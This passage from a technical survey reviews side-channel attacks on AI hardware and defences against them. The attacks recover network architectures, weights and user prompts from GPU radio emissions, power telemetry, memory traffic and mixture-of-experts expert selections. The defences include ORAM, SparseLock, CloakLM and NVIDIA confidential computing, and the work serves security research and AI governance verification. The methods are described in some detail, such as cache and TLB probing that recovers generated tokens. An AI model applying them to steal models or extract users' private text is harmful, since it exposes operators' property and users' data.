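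Kurian and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.91% across 18 published networks for image recognition, object detection and pose estimation. To get each network's error rate, they divided the number of changes needed to correct the recovered list of settings by the length of the list. They recovered 14 of the networks without error. In MobileNet V2, they got one of 308 settings wrong, recovering 963 outputs for a fully connected layer that has 965.

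That figure assumes the attacker guesses the connections correctly. The emissions show that the chip is adding or joining two sets of values, but not which earlier layer supplied the second set. Kurian and colleagues could identify the source for additions by setting layers' weights to zero in the victim's network, which requires much more access than measuring emissions. This method did not work for joined layers. A wrong guess about a connection did not affect the layers recovered after it.

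Checking a design that the chip's operator had declared would take much less work, because the checker could run the declared network on an identical chip and compare the recordings without any search. The confusion between 963 and 965 outputs suggests that such a check could miss small differences.

### Memory activity as a radio signal

Xiao, Feng and colleagues replaced the probe with an antenna in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their attack, ModelSpy, uses radio waves that travel several metres, while the magnetic field that Maia and colleagues measured fades within a short distance of the cable.

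Parts of a GPU, including its memory clock and voltage regulators, emit radio waves continuously. When a network reads or writes memory, the strength of these waves changes. AM radio carries sound in the same way, by varying the strength of a steady wave called the carrier. Xiao and colleagues write the received signal as

s(t) = carrier(t) × activity(t)

where activity(t) is the pattern of memory accesses over time. A convolution, a pooling layer and an attention layer use memory differently, so the signal rises and falls as the network moves between them. Arithmetic and control circuits also affect the signal, but its overall shape matches a record of memory activity from inside the GPU.

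Xiao and colleagues used this similarity to reduce the work of training their decoder, a transformer. Memory records are easier to collect than emissions because NVIDIA's profiling software can record them automatically and label each moment with the layer that is running. The researchers trained the decoder on memory records from 2,300 networks, then adjusted it with emissions from 260 others. The initial training on memory records raised accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6% for layer labels and from 86.2% to about 94% for dimensions and other settings.

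The memory records captured read and write activity 10,000 times a second, without addresses, and helped the decoder learn to recognise layers. A governance log with that much detail would probably be easier to interpret than the radio signal, since it would have no interference. Xiao and colleagues tested the finished decoder only on emissions, so they did not measure its accuracy on memory records alone.

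### What ModelSpy's percentages measure

The tests covered 260 networks that the decoder had not seen in training, on five consumer GPUs (the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti). Some were variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT, an early transformer for analysing text. The others were random convolutional, recurrent, transformer and fully connected networks. Networks in the whole collection had between 2 and 152 layers. The antenna was normally one metre from the computer.

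The 97.6% is the share of time steps, each a tenth of a millisecond, that the decoder labelled with the correct type of layer. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes it as the accuracy of reconstructing the layer structure, which overstates the result. Suppose a network has ten convolutions of 97 time steps each and ten ReLUs of 3 time steps each. A decoder that labelled everything as convolution would get 97% of the time steps right but miss half the layers.

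By the stricter measure of missed, added or mislabelled layers, ModelSpy averaged 14 errors per 100 layers. It made about 5 for variants of AlexNet, 9 for BERT and 20 for ResNet-101. When Xiao and colleagues retrained Maia and colleagues' method on the same radio signals, it labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly but made 49 errors per 100 layers.

The attack estimated settings such as filter widths in convolutions and the width and number of attention heads in transformers, and the 94.0% is the share of these estimates that were correct. Accuracy was above 89% for convolutional and transformer layers, 84.2% for fully connected layers and 78.3% for LSTMs, which consist of many short operations. None of these percentages is the share of networks that the attack recovered completely.

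Xiao and colleagues tested other conditions on one GPU, the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 networks per condition. The first row differs slightly from the averages for all five GPUs.

| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind a wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
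| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Decoder trained on PyTorch, network running in TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

At seven metres, the share of correctly labelled time steps fell to 42.3%, and Xiao and colleagues give six metres as the working limit. Walls made little difference. Changing the software framework reduced accuracy more than five metres of distance did, though training on both frameworks restored accuracy for layer labels to at least 95%. Accuracy averaged 70.5% when training on one generation of GPU and testing on another.

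The decoder can recognise only the layer types and settings in its training data, so it could fail on an unusual design, such as one with filters of even width. Fused operations were less of a problem, because Xiao and colleagues could add a label for each combination, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU.

The results for BERT do not carry over directly to a chatbot writing an answer. BERT processes a whole text at once, and the networks in these tests ran on batches of at least 64 inputs. A language model that produces one token at a time runs many short kernels, and short operations were the hardest for ModelSpy to identify. At the kernel launch rate Gu and colleagues recorded for GPT-Neo, 10,000 measurements a second would give only one or two per kernel. The receiver takes millions of samples a second, so an attacker could keep more detail, but the signal would also be noisier. Xiao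 and colleagues show that they can detect emissions from larger language models, but do not report how accurately they could reconstruct those models.

### Weights from a GPU's matrix circuits

Emissions can also reveal weights on a GPU, though so far only for much smaller networks. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from Tensor Cores, the circuits that modern NVIDIA GPUs use for matrix multiplication. Earlier work had targeted the general-purpose circuits, which large networks use less.

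The researchers attacked a Jetson Orin Nano running a network of two convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of size 3 × 3. They placed a probe close to the chip and used correlation power analysis, with two changes that make the parallel computation easier to interpret.

First, Horvath and colleagues predicted the power consumption of a whole group of threads instead of a single thread. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that work on related data at the same time, so the power depends on all of them. An attacker who models one thread has to treat the other 31 as noise.

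They also combined several calculations that involve the same weight, which reduces the number of recordings required. A convolution multiplies each weight by values from many positions in the image, and every product gives the attacker more evidence about the weight. The same approach could work for a language model, which multiplies each weight by values from every token in the prompt.

An attacker may not need to extract all of a large language model's billions of weights. Many developers start from a public model and adapt it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA might train two 4,096 × 8 matrices, or 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. An attacker who has the public model would need to extract only the additional weights.

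Horvath and colleagues also recorded electromagnetic emissions from an RTX 4090 through glass, at a distance of 100 centimetres, while it ran a language model. They describe this part of the work as exploratory. The emissions still carried information at that distance, and they examined the effects of the weights, the number of tokens and the batch size. These results fall far short of copying a complete language model. The attack also requires known inputs, which someone passively observing a data centre would not normally have.

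### From one GPU to a data centre

*Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, recovers the inputs to a network from an Edge TPU's emissions. They say that attacks requiring physical access are a risk for small devices but are not feasible in a cloud data centre. The claim about data centres is reasonable for an outsider, who cannot usually get within six metres of a server, but less so for an employee, or for an inspector with permission to install sensors.

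For anyone inside the building, the main difficulty is the number of GPUs. ModelSpy's antenna recorded one computer with one GPU, but a data centre may have dozens of GPUs of the same model within a few metres, all emitting at similar frequencies. Their signals would overlap, and separating them is harder than removing Wi-Fi interference. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas, but leave this for future work.

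Sensors close to the hardware avoid much of this problem. Maia and colleagues could tell apart the signals from GPUs in one workstation when their power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Many data-centre GPUs plug directly into a circuit board, so each may not have its own cable, but a verifier could in principle put its own current sensor on each server's power supply. In a server with eight GPUs, that sensor would measure the sum of all eight signals.

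Large models also run across several GPUs. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of the layers, a recording of one GPU covers only the layers it holds. The observer would have to record all eight and put the parts in order.

Other work on the same GPU also adds noise. Maia and colleagues ran unrelated computations in the background while recording networks that used 10% to 45% of the GPU on their own. Accuracy deteriorated once the background work took about 35% of the GPU, and fell below half when it took 45% to 50%. A commercial service that processes many requests at once may have no clear gaps between layers.

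The five GPUs in the ModelSpy tests also differ from most data-centre GPUs for AI in how their memory is connected. Their memory chips are mounted on the circuit board, while most data-centre GPUs for AI use HBM, which has much shorter connections to the processor. The shorter connections could change the strength and frequency of the emissions, but the tests on consumer cards cannot show by how much.

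Training might be easier to observe than individual requests because it is repetitive, so an observer could combine recordings to reduce noise. The same repetition helped Wei and colleagues on a shared GPU. Maia and colleagues expect combining recordings to improve accuracy, but they tested only networks in use. To study training, they would first have to separate the forward pass from the calculations that update the weights.

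## 2025 and 2026: transformers, and leaks that depend on the data

Most of the attacks so far targeted convolutional networks, in which nearly every layer has its own dimensions. A transformer repeats one layer many times, so an observer has fewer numbers to find. But many recent transformers choose which weights to read based on the text they are processing, so a detailed record of their memory traffic can expose what users wrote as well as the model's design.

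### How repetition helps an observer

Nearly all the layers in a plain transformer have the same structure, so an observer who has measured one well mainly needs to find out how many there are. Averaging n aligned recordings of the same computation also reduces random noise by a factor of √n. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens performs 3,200 layer computations, so averaging could reduce the noise to about 1/57 of its original level. These computations are not identical, because attention takes longer as the text grows.

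In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded this repetition with a probe just under the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. The computer was running Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. In a plot of the recording for a single token, the model's 16 transformer layers appear one after another, clearly enough to count by eye. They are followed by the large multiplication that gives each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary a score. ModelSpy's results also fit this pattern, with fewer errors per 100 layers on BERT than on ResNet-101.

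Some newer designs are less uniform. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super, which alternate attention with layers that compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. An observer would have to work out how the different layers are arranged as well as their dimensions.

Commercial serving makes repeated layers harder to use as a clue to the architecture. A service processes tokens from many users together, and the mix changes at each step, so the copies of a layer no longer take the same time. Fused attention kernels also remove some of the boundaries within a layer. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of every matrix, instead of an eighth of the layers, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix looks like 4,096 × 512 on each one. Someone watching a single GPU would underestimate the model's size unless they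 knew how the operator had divided it.

### Layers and heads from power and temperature

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify transformer designs from a GPU's power draw and temperature. They read both about seven times a second, without administrator rights, using NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi.

The first experiment used a small translation model on a laptop GPU, the GTX 1660 Ti. The model had one encoder layer, which processes the original sentence, and one decoder layer, which writes the translation one word at a time. Power rose to about 6 watts during encoding, then climbed in steps to 20 watts as the decoder's sequence grew. A convolutional network drew a steady 27.5 watts. Transformers with more layers drew more power and produced more steps.

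The main tests used an A40, a data-centre GPU. Chaudhuri and colleagues made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, trained classifiers on 80% of them and tested on the rest.

| Models | What the classifier had to choose between | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine custom language models | 8, 12, 16 or 32 attention heads | 100% |
| Four of these, each with 16 heads | 12, 24, 32 or 48 encoder and decoder layers | 96.25% |
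| Eight published language models | Four model families | 89% on average |
| Four models from the T5 family | 8, 12, 16 or 32 attention heads | 100% |
| Two translation models from Meta | 12 or 24 encoder and decoder layers | 100% |
| Eight published image transformers | Four developers | 84.75% on average |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Each of the four T5 models has a different number of heads, so a classifier can get that number right just by recognising the model. The training and test data both contained recordings of the same models, and the classifiers were never tested on an unfamiliar design. Each reading covers about 140 milliseconds, far longer than a GPU needs for one layer of a model this size. The classifiers were therefore probably recognising each known model by how heavily it loads the GPU, without distinguishing its layers.

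The method used by Chaudhuri and colleagues also does not recover the model width or the feed-forward width, which help determine a model's size. When they built a copy of a translation model with 6 encoder layers, 6 decoder layers and 8 heads, they tried feed-forward widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and all three copies translated about equally well. The correct width might not matter to someone stealing the model, but it matters for estimating the model's size. At a model width of 512, an encoder layer has about 1.6 million weights with the smallest feed-forward width and 3.1 million with the largest. Knowing the number of heads does not help with this estimate, because the heads usually divide up matrices whose total size stays the same however many heads there are.

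Running matrix multiplications on the GPU at the same time reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly, and it still identified the model family 89.25% of the time on average. Dividing the GPU into partitions does not hide the readings, because the sensors cover the whole chip. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should disable telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing, its name for running inside a trusted execution environment.

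A faster power recording would probably show more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and ran 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Most of the signal from AI work lay below about 20 kHz, a frequency nearly 3,000 times higher than seven readings a second. They used the recordings to distinguish training from inference and did not try to recover architectures.

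### Memory reads that depend on the text

In a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, the text changes only the values in the calculation. Emissions depend slightly on those values, and Alhalawani and colleagues used them to identify, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 medical and private words the Raspberry Pi was writing. They recorded each word 2,415 times with a single prompt template, though training on 250 recordings per word gave 89.0% accuracy. For words outside the training data, the right token was among their top 100 guesses 67% of the time. A memory trace that leaves out the contents of memory would not contain this signal.

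In a mixture-of-experts model, the text does change which memory addresses the processor reads. In each layer, a small component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token, and the k experts with the highest scores process it. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first and third experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs in proportions of 0.73 and 0.27. The processor reads only those two experts' weights. For another token, the router might choose the second and fourth experts, whose weights are elsewhere in memory.

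In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) mainly studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model with 64 experts in each of 26 layers. In each layer, the router chooses six experts per token. Each expert has 8.65 million weights, or 17.3 MB at two bytes per weight, so a layer reads about 104 MB of expert weights per token, whichever six it uses. With one user and one token at a time, an observer who counted only bytes would get the same total for every token, but one who saw addresses could tell the tokens apart.

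The pattern is less detailed while the model processes the prompt, because the software sorts the prompt's tokens by expert and runs each expert once on all its tokens. For example, if the first token uses experts 1 and 3, the second uses 1 and 2, and the third uses 1 and 3, an observer can learn that expert 1 processed three tokens, expert 2 processed one and expert 3 processed two, but not which tokens they were. Ding and colleagues call these totals the expert load. When the model writes its answer one token at a time, the observer can in principle see the exact set of experts for each token.

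Both patterns vary with the meaning of the prompt. Ding and colleagues compared prompts about the common cold with prompts about haemophilia and found a clear difference in the load on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Only 85 experts differed between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

### Recovering text from known selections

Ding and colleagues first tested how much the selections reveal to an attacker who knows them exactly. They recorded the selections with code added to the model, so this test involved no side channel.

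A classifier used the expert load of a short medical prompt to try to pick the right illness out of 116. It was correct for 99.9% of prompts that followed a known template and 56.5% of free-text prompts, compared with 0.86% for random guessing. TinyMixtral, which has only four experts per layer, leaked much less, and the classifier's accuracy was 47.3% for templated prompts and 9.5% for free text.

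Answers were easier to reconstruct, because the attacker has a separate set of experts for every token. A simple statistical model recovered 91.5% to 93.6% of the tokens in three collections of answers. Many of the wrong tokens were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "home" for "house". Accuracy fell to between 67.8% and 86.3% when the model was trained on a different collection, but training on all three restored it to over 91%.

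Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, worked only with recorded selections, from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Each of its 24 layers chooses 4 experts out of 32. The number of possible choices in one layer is

32! / (4! × 28!) = 35,960

which is about 15.1 bits of information, or 363 bits over 24 layers. The real amount is lower because the router favours some combinations and the layers' choices are related. Adding up their estimates for the individual layers gives at most 206 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits, so there is plenty of room for the selections to give the token away, although some of the information concerns the surrounding text instead.

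Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 32 tokens, and trained networks to turn the model's expert selections back into text. A network that processed each token separately got 63.1% of tokens right. A transformer that processed the whole passage got 91.2%, because neighbouring words help identify uncertain ones. Replacing some selections with random experts lowered the accuracy but did not remove the leak.

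These figures cannot be compared directly with Ding and colleagues' results, which came from a different model and from text with a much smaller vocabulary. Nuriyev and Kulp also gave their attacker a complete record of expert selections from all 24 layers. They recorded these selections while the model read whole passages at once, when someone watching the hardware would normally see only the totals for each expert. Their decoder should apply more directly to a model writing an answer, but they did not test that, or passages much longer than 32 tokens.

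### Obtaining the selections through a side channel

Ding and colleagues also obtained the selections from outside the model, on a workstation with a 12-core AMD processor and an NVIDIA A6000.

When the model ran on the CPU, the attacker shared its memory pages and used a relative of Flush+Reload that works on whole pages instead of cache lines. Before each token, the attacker had the operating system move the first page of every expert out of memory, then timed a read of each page after the token was processed. This correctly identified 99.2% of the active experts.

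On the GPU, the attacker used the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recent address translations in which each entry covers 32 MB of memory. The attacker filled the buffer with their own translations, waited for a token, and then timed reads in the regions that held the experts. The attack was 94.3% accurate. Neighbouring experts share a region, which causes mistakes. In one example, the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, and the attacker wrongly added 61.

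The attacker measured the expert load on the GPU by reading performance counters, which show how many threads each expert uses. Ding and colleagues say this does not require administrator rights, but Chaudhuri and colleagues say newer GPUs often disable such counters or restrict them to administrators.

The table compares the results from exact selections with those from side channels. Only Ding and colleagues tested both.

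| Task | Exact selections | Side channel on the CPU | Side channel on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness in a short templated prompt (Ding and colleagues) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens of the answer (Ding and colleagues) | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |
| Tokens of web text (Nuriyev and Kulp) | 91.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first row is the easiest version of the task. There is no side-channel result for free-text prompts, for which even exact selections gave 56.5%. The attacker also had to share the model's memory with the victim and stay synchronized with every token. When three other users ran the same model, the share of experts identified correctly fell to 81.4% on the CPU and 68.3% on the GPU. Ding and colleagues left the study of models spread over several devices to future work.

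### Images that take different amounts of work

Experts are not the only reason a model's workload can depend on its input. Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Older ones shrink every picture to the same square. Newer ones, such as LLaVA-NeXT, cut a picture into a grid of m × n tiles to suit its shape and add a reduced view of the whole, so the number of pieces is

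m × n + 1

A portrait picture with a 1 × 2 grid gives three pieces, and a square one with a 2 × 2 grid gives five. On an Intel CPU, LLaVA-NeXT took about 48 seconds for a portrait picture and 110 seconds for a square one, so any program on the machine could tell them apart by timing the burst of activity. Qwen2-VL took about 60% longer for square pictures. LLaVA v1.5, which uses a fixed size, took nearly the same time for every shape. Always processing five pieces would hide the shape, but it would more than double the time for a portrait picture.

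Hadad and Guri also tried to learn what the pictures contained by counting reads that missed the last-level cache. Among square pictures, the count ranged from 16.9 billion for random noise to 17.9 billion for images resembling X-rays. A classifier using both timing and cache counts chose the right category out of four 84% of the time. Two categories were portrait and two were square, and timing separated the shapes without error. The cache counts were therefore needed only to distinguish the two categories within each shape, where guessing would be right half the time.

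This part of the evidence is weak. The pictures were synthetic, and the difference disappeared on an AMD chip with a larger cache. Hadad and Guri suggest that attention uses more memory for detailed pictures, but ordinary attention reads the same addresses whatever a picture shows, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The timing result has a simple explanation and appeared on both chips.

When a vision-language model also has experts, its choice of experts reveals more about the picture. Ding and colleagues used the exact expert load of DeepSeek-VL2, another small open model, to identify which of 300 celebrities a photograph showed. The first guess was right 25% of the time, compared with 0.33% by chance.

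### The same addresses reveal the design and the text

To count the experts in a model, an observer has to record enough tokens for every expert to appear. If DeepSeek-V2 Lite chose its experts evenly and independently, the average number of experts seen in one layer after n tokens would be

64 × (1 − (58/64)ⁿ)

That is 61 experts after 32 tokens and practically all 64 after 100, so a hundred tokens of traffic would be enough to establish this part of the design. But if the log recorded the addresses for each token separately, anyone with a suitable decoder could probably reconstruct much of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp advise companies to protect logs of expert selections as carefully as the text.

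Combining tokens makes the text much harder to recover but keeps the design visible. If a service processed one token from each of 32 users together, the same formula gives 61 of 64 experts in use at each step, so an observer could infer little about any one user from the list of experts. A log that listed only the regions read in each minute would have a similar effect. Totals for each expert are riskier because Ding and colleagues inferred illnesses from such totals, although each set covered only one prompt.

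The evidence on text comes from models with about 20 billion weights or fewer, running on a single device for one user. Large models often have more experts, and the weak results for TinyMixtral suggest that more experts could mean a larger leak. Large services also combine many users' tokens, which should reduce the leak. Splitting the model over many GPUs makes its dimensions harder to measure, but Nuriyev and Kulp point out that if each expert has its own GPU, an observer can identify the expert just by seeing which GPU is active.

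Even coarse power readings can carry some personal information. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a GPU's own telemetry as preserving privacy, and for most purposes it reveals far less than addresses do. But Fu and colleagues found an exception in mixture-of-experts models that keep a running summary of a conversation. The summary affects which experts the router chooses, so the same harmless question can cause different computation depending on what the user said earlier. Using an ordinary account on the host, they read the power of a whole A100 while the model ran in one partition, and predicted the age of the person whose writing the model had processed. The attacker could repeatedly send the same public questions in the victim's session to calibrate the measurements, which a reader of a stored log could not do.

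## 2019 to 2026: attempts to hide the traffic

Encryption leaves memory addresses visible, so since 2019 researchers have proposed several ways to disguise them. Chip makers have instead concentrated on encrypting the links around a processor and keeping other software out of its memory.

### Moving data after every access

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is the most thorough way to hide addresses. When a program requests a block of data, the chip reads several blocks, uses the requested one, and writes it back at a new random location. The next request for the same block goes to a different address, so an observer cannot tell that the program has used the same data twice. This removes the read-after-write pattern that Hua and colleagues used to find the start of each layer.

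Liu and colleagues consider ORAM impractical for neural networks because memory traffic already limits their speed. Even the best schemes make at least about log N memory accesses for each access the program needs, where N is the number of addresses. A model with 7 billion two-byte weights fills about 220 million blocks of 64 bytes, and log₂ of 220 million is about 28. If memory traffic grew 28-fold, a model generating 60 tokens a second would slow to about two.

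ORAM also leaves the total number of accesses visible, so an observer who knew how much traffic the scheme added could still estimate a model's size.

### Shuffling only where layers meet

Liu and colleagues designed a defence with less overhead. A neural network uses its data in a predictable order, so the chip can shuffle a region of memory once and then read each value from its new address, without moving it again after every access.

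Suppose addresses 1 to 4 hold the values A, B, C and D. The chip reads all four in order, then encrypts them and writes them back in the order C, A, D, B. An observer sees four reads followed by four writes, all in address order, whatever the new arrangement is. When the chip later reads address 1, the observer does not know that it is retrieving C.

To limit the extra traffic, the chip shuffles only the addresses it uses shortly before and after a new layer begins. Liu and colleagues add two more measures.

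- **Random layout.** When the developer compiles the network, the compiler scatters its data across memory. Inputs and weights no longer occupy separate continuous stretches, so an observer cannot tell them apart by location. This adds no traffic while the network runs.
- **Dummy accesses.** The chip reads and writes every shuffled address once, even if the network doesn't need it to.

With all three measures in place, an observer who counts the addresses used between two layer boundaries learns only upper limits:

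inputs + weights ≤ reads

outputs ≤ writes

Without the dummy accesses, both sides would be equal. The observer would also be unsure exactly where the boundaries were.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on the four small simulated networks they had used to repeat Hua and colleagues' attack. The table gives the extra memory accesses for the full defence.

| Most addresses shuffled at each boundary | Average of four networks | Five-layer network | Eight-layer network |
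|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5% | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| 128 | 11.2% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| 256 | 16.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 87.6% | 17.4% |

The overhead depends on how large the shuffled region is compared with the layers, so it should be lower for networks with bigger layers. Without any defence, the traces left at most eight candidate architectures for each network. With the full defence, the number of candidates grew exponentially as the chip shuffled more addresses, and it was many orders of magnitude higher than with any partial version. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every address outside the processor, knows which defences are in use and can distinguish the shuffling from the network's own traffic.

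Even when the candidate set is large, an observer can still estimate the network's size. AlexNet's second layer reads 69,984 inputs and 614,400 weights, or 684,384 values in total. If the chip shuffled 512 addresses at each end of the layer, the uncertain boundaries and dummy reads could change the observer's count by at most about 2,000, or 0.3%. That would upset equations that need exact whole numbers, but the observer would still know the layer's approximate size.

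Repeated recordings could weaken the defence further if the chip shuffled a new region on every run. Every region must contain the boundary, so an observer could compare the runs to narrow down where it is.

### Loops that show through the disguise

Accelerators work through a layer's tiles in nested loops, so their memory traffic repeats. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023) measured these loops by treating the sequence of tiles as a signal and applying a Fourier transform, which finds how often patterns recur. For the first layer of VGG-16, the result had three clear peaks, one for each of three nested loops. The positions of the peaks gave the loop sizes, which depend on the layer's dimensions.

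Simple disguises can leave these peaks in place. Suppose an accelerator returns to the same tile of weights every 15 accesses. If the compiler moves that tile to a random address, the interval stays the same. If the chip adds three dummy accesses to each pass, the interval becomes 18, which is just as regular. Varying the number of dummies would blur the peak but would also add traffic.

Shrivastava and Sarangi also tested NeurObfuscator, a 2021 defence that disguises the network itself by padding its inputs, widening its layers and filters, and splitting or merging layers. This requires a lot of extra computation, and the read-after-write links between layers remain visible. Traffic volume still had a correlation of 0.959 with the parameters the defence was meant to hide.

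Networks with many zero weights need a different kind of protection. Developers often remove unimportant weights to save memory, and some accelerators then compress the data by storing only non-zero values. This compression defeats attacks that simply count addresses, but an attack called HuffDuff exploits the compressed sizes. The attacker sends images that are zero except at one pixel and observes how many non-zero outputs the chip stores. In one dimension, with a filter of width 5 and no zero weights, a pixel at the edge affects three outputs, the next pixel affects four, and pixels further in affect five. The point where the count stops rising gives the filter width.

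### Packing tiles into equal bins

SparseLock is a design for an accelerator that hides both kinds of pattern. The chip compresses and encrypts each tile, then packs the tiles into bins of a fixed size, 60 kB in the tests. It always reads or writes a whole bin, and a table inside the chip records where each tile is.

Suppose four tiles compress to 20, 25, 30 and 10 kB. The first two go into one 60 kB bin, because the third would not fit, and the other two go into the next. An observer sees two 60 kB transfers but does not know how many tiles each contains. The number of tiles per bin varies with how well the data compress, which disrupts the regular intervals. The chip also keeps some outputs in its own memory, which hides links between layers.

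The HuffDuff attack narrowed the candidates for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to between 40 and 70. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that SparseLock raises the number to 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ for VGG-16 and 5.1 × 10⁹⁶ for ResNet-18, close to the number of designs an attacker would have to consider before taking any measurements. These figures show that SparseLock stops HuffDuff from working, but a different attack might still narrow the options.

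The results for networks without many zeros are weaker. The correlation between traffic volume and the hidden parameters was 0.566 with SparseLock, compared with 0.959 with NeurObfuscator, which is lower but still substantial. SparseLock relies on compression for its randomness, so weights that barely compress would produce tiles of similar sizes and a more regular pattern.

SparseLock made the simulated accelerator 1.7 times as fast as one without it, because compression reduced the memory traffic. Compression without the bins made it 2.5 times as fast, so the protection reduced the possible speed by about a third. The design assumes an attacker who can control the operating system or tap the memory bus and can send chosen inputs, but cannot see inside the package that contains the processor and accelerator.

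### Scattering a language model across GPU memory

A company that rents GPUs cannot add new circuits to them, so Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) tried in *CloakLM* to protect a model's weights with software alone. Serving programs normally store each layer's weights in long continuous stretches of GPU memory, in the order the model uses them. Anyone who obtains a raw copy of the memory can use that order to reassemble the model.

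CloakLM makes three changes to the way the software handles weights.

- It sends extra traffic over the PCIe link, which leaves less capacity for someone trying to copy the memory.
- It loads the layers in random order, so the order of transfers no longer matches the model's design.
- It scatters the weights across physical memory in pages of 2 MB and can rearrange them while the model is in use.

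CloakLM reduced the share of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) stored in continuous stretches of GPU memory from 91% to 2%. Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from copies of GPU memory by testing different arrangements of the pieces until the output was correct. Within about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 GB of an unprotected model, but not even 64 MB of one protected by CloakLM.

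They also emulated the Hermes attack on PCIe traffic, because they lacked the equipment to tap a real link. Random loading reduced the accuracy of a copied two-category image classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Most of the delay comes when the model loads. The extra PCIe traffic added 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. Rearranging the pages took about 1.6 seconds for the smaller model. Individual steps of the model were no slower, and overall performance stayed stable when the software rearranged the pages every 1,500 steps. Assuming 20 milliseconds per step, the model would pause for 1.6 seconds in every 30, or about 5% of the time, so rearranging the pages much more often would slow it down considerably.

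CloakLM is designed to make copying the weights harder, not to keep the architecture secret. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture and that the host computer and its software are trustworthy. Scattering the pages would do little to hide the architecture from someone with a full memory trace. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at two bytes per weight fills sixteen pages, and the GPU reads all sixteen during the same multiplication wherever they are stored. That person could group the pages by when they were read and recover the matrix's approximate size.

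### What NVIDIA's confidential computing hides

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the server's main processor to its GPU. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine that the cloud provider's software cannot read. Before data cross the PCIe link, the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them in a protected region of its own memory. On Blackwell GPUs, the mode also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

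Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined the mode on a single H100. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's software to follow data between the processor and the GPU, and checked what a hostile host could see.

| Type of traffic | What the protection covers | What the host can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and progress |
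| Memory transfers by the GPU's control processor | Data | Differences in time between small and large transfers |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents of each report | When a new error occurs |
| Management of memory shared with the processor | Most commands and data | Some command queues and completion signals |
| Clearing of memory | Commands are signed against tampering but not encrypted | The commands and completion signals |

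The table leaves out the traffic that matters most for recovering an architecture. NVIDIA's CUDA software, part of which is closed source, sends the weights, the kernel code and the arguments that launch each kernel. Gu, Valdez and colleagues expect the software to encrypt this information but could not confirm this. If they are right, an attacker can no longer use the Hermes attack's method of reading a layer's dimensions from the PCIe link. They warn that the remaining metadata and timing could still reveal something about the computation.

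The mode also blocks most of the host's access to the GPU's control registers, which are small stores of settings and status information. Gu, Valdez and colleagues scanned the registers and found that the share returning a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02% with the mode on. That still left 1,042 readable fields, most of them without public documentation.

Data in the GPU's memory are unencrypted, protected only by access rules that stop other software from reading them and by the packaging around the HBM. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe the connections inside, which is difficult and could easily destroy the chip. The mode therefore does not disguise addresses on the memory bus, and encryption does not remove the power and radio signals that a GPU gives off.

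Jain and colleagues estimate that this kind of protection adds roughly 10% to 20% to latency. They also note that it does not cover the ordinary network links between racks. A large model spread across several racks would need separate encryption on those links, and the volume and timing of the traffic would still be visible.

### Attacks on the server's memory bus in 2025

The GPU's protection also depends on the TEE in the server's main processor, whose memory is easier to reach because it is usually on removable modules. Someone with access to the machine can put a device between a module and its socket. Three research projects used such devices in 2025 to defeat the protection in Intel or AMD servers.

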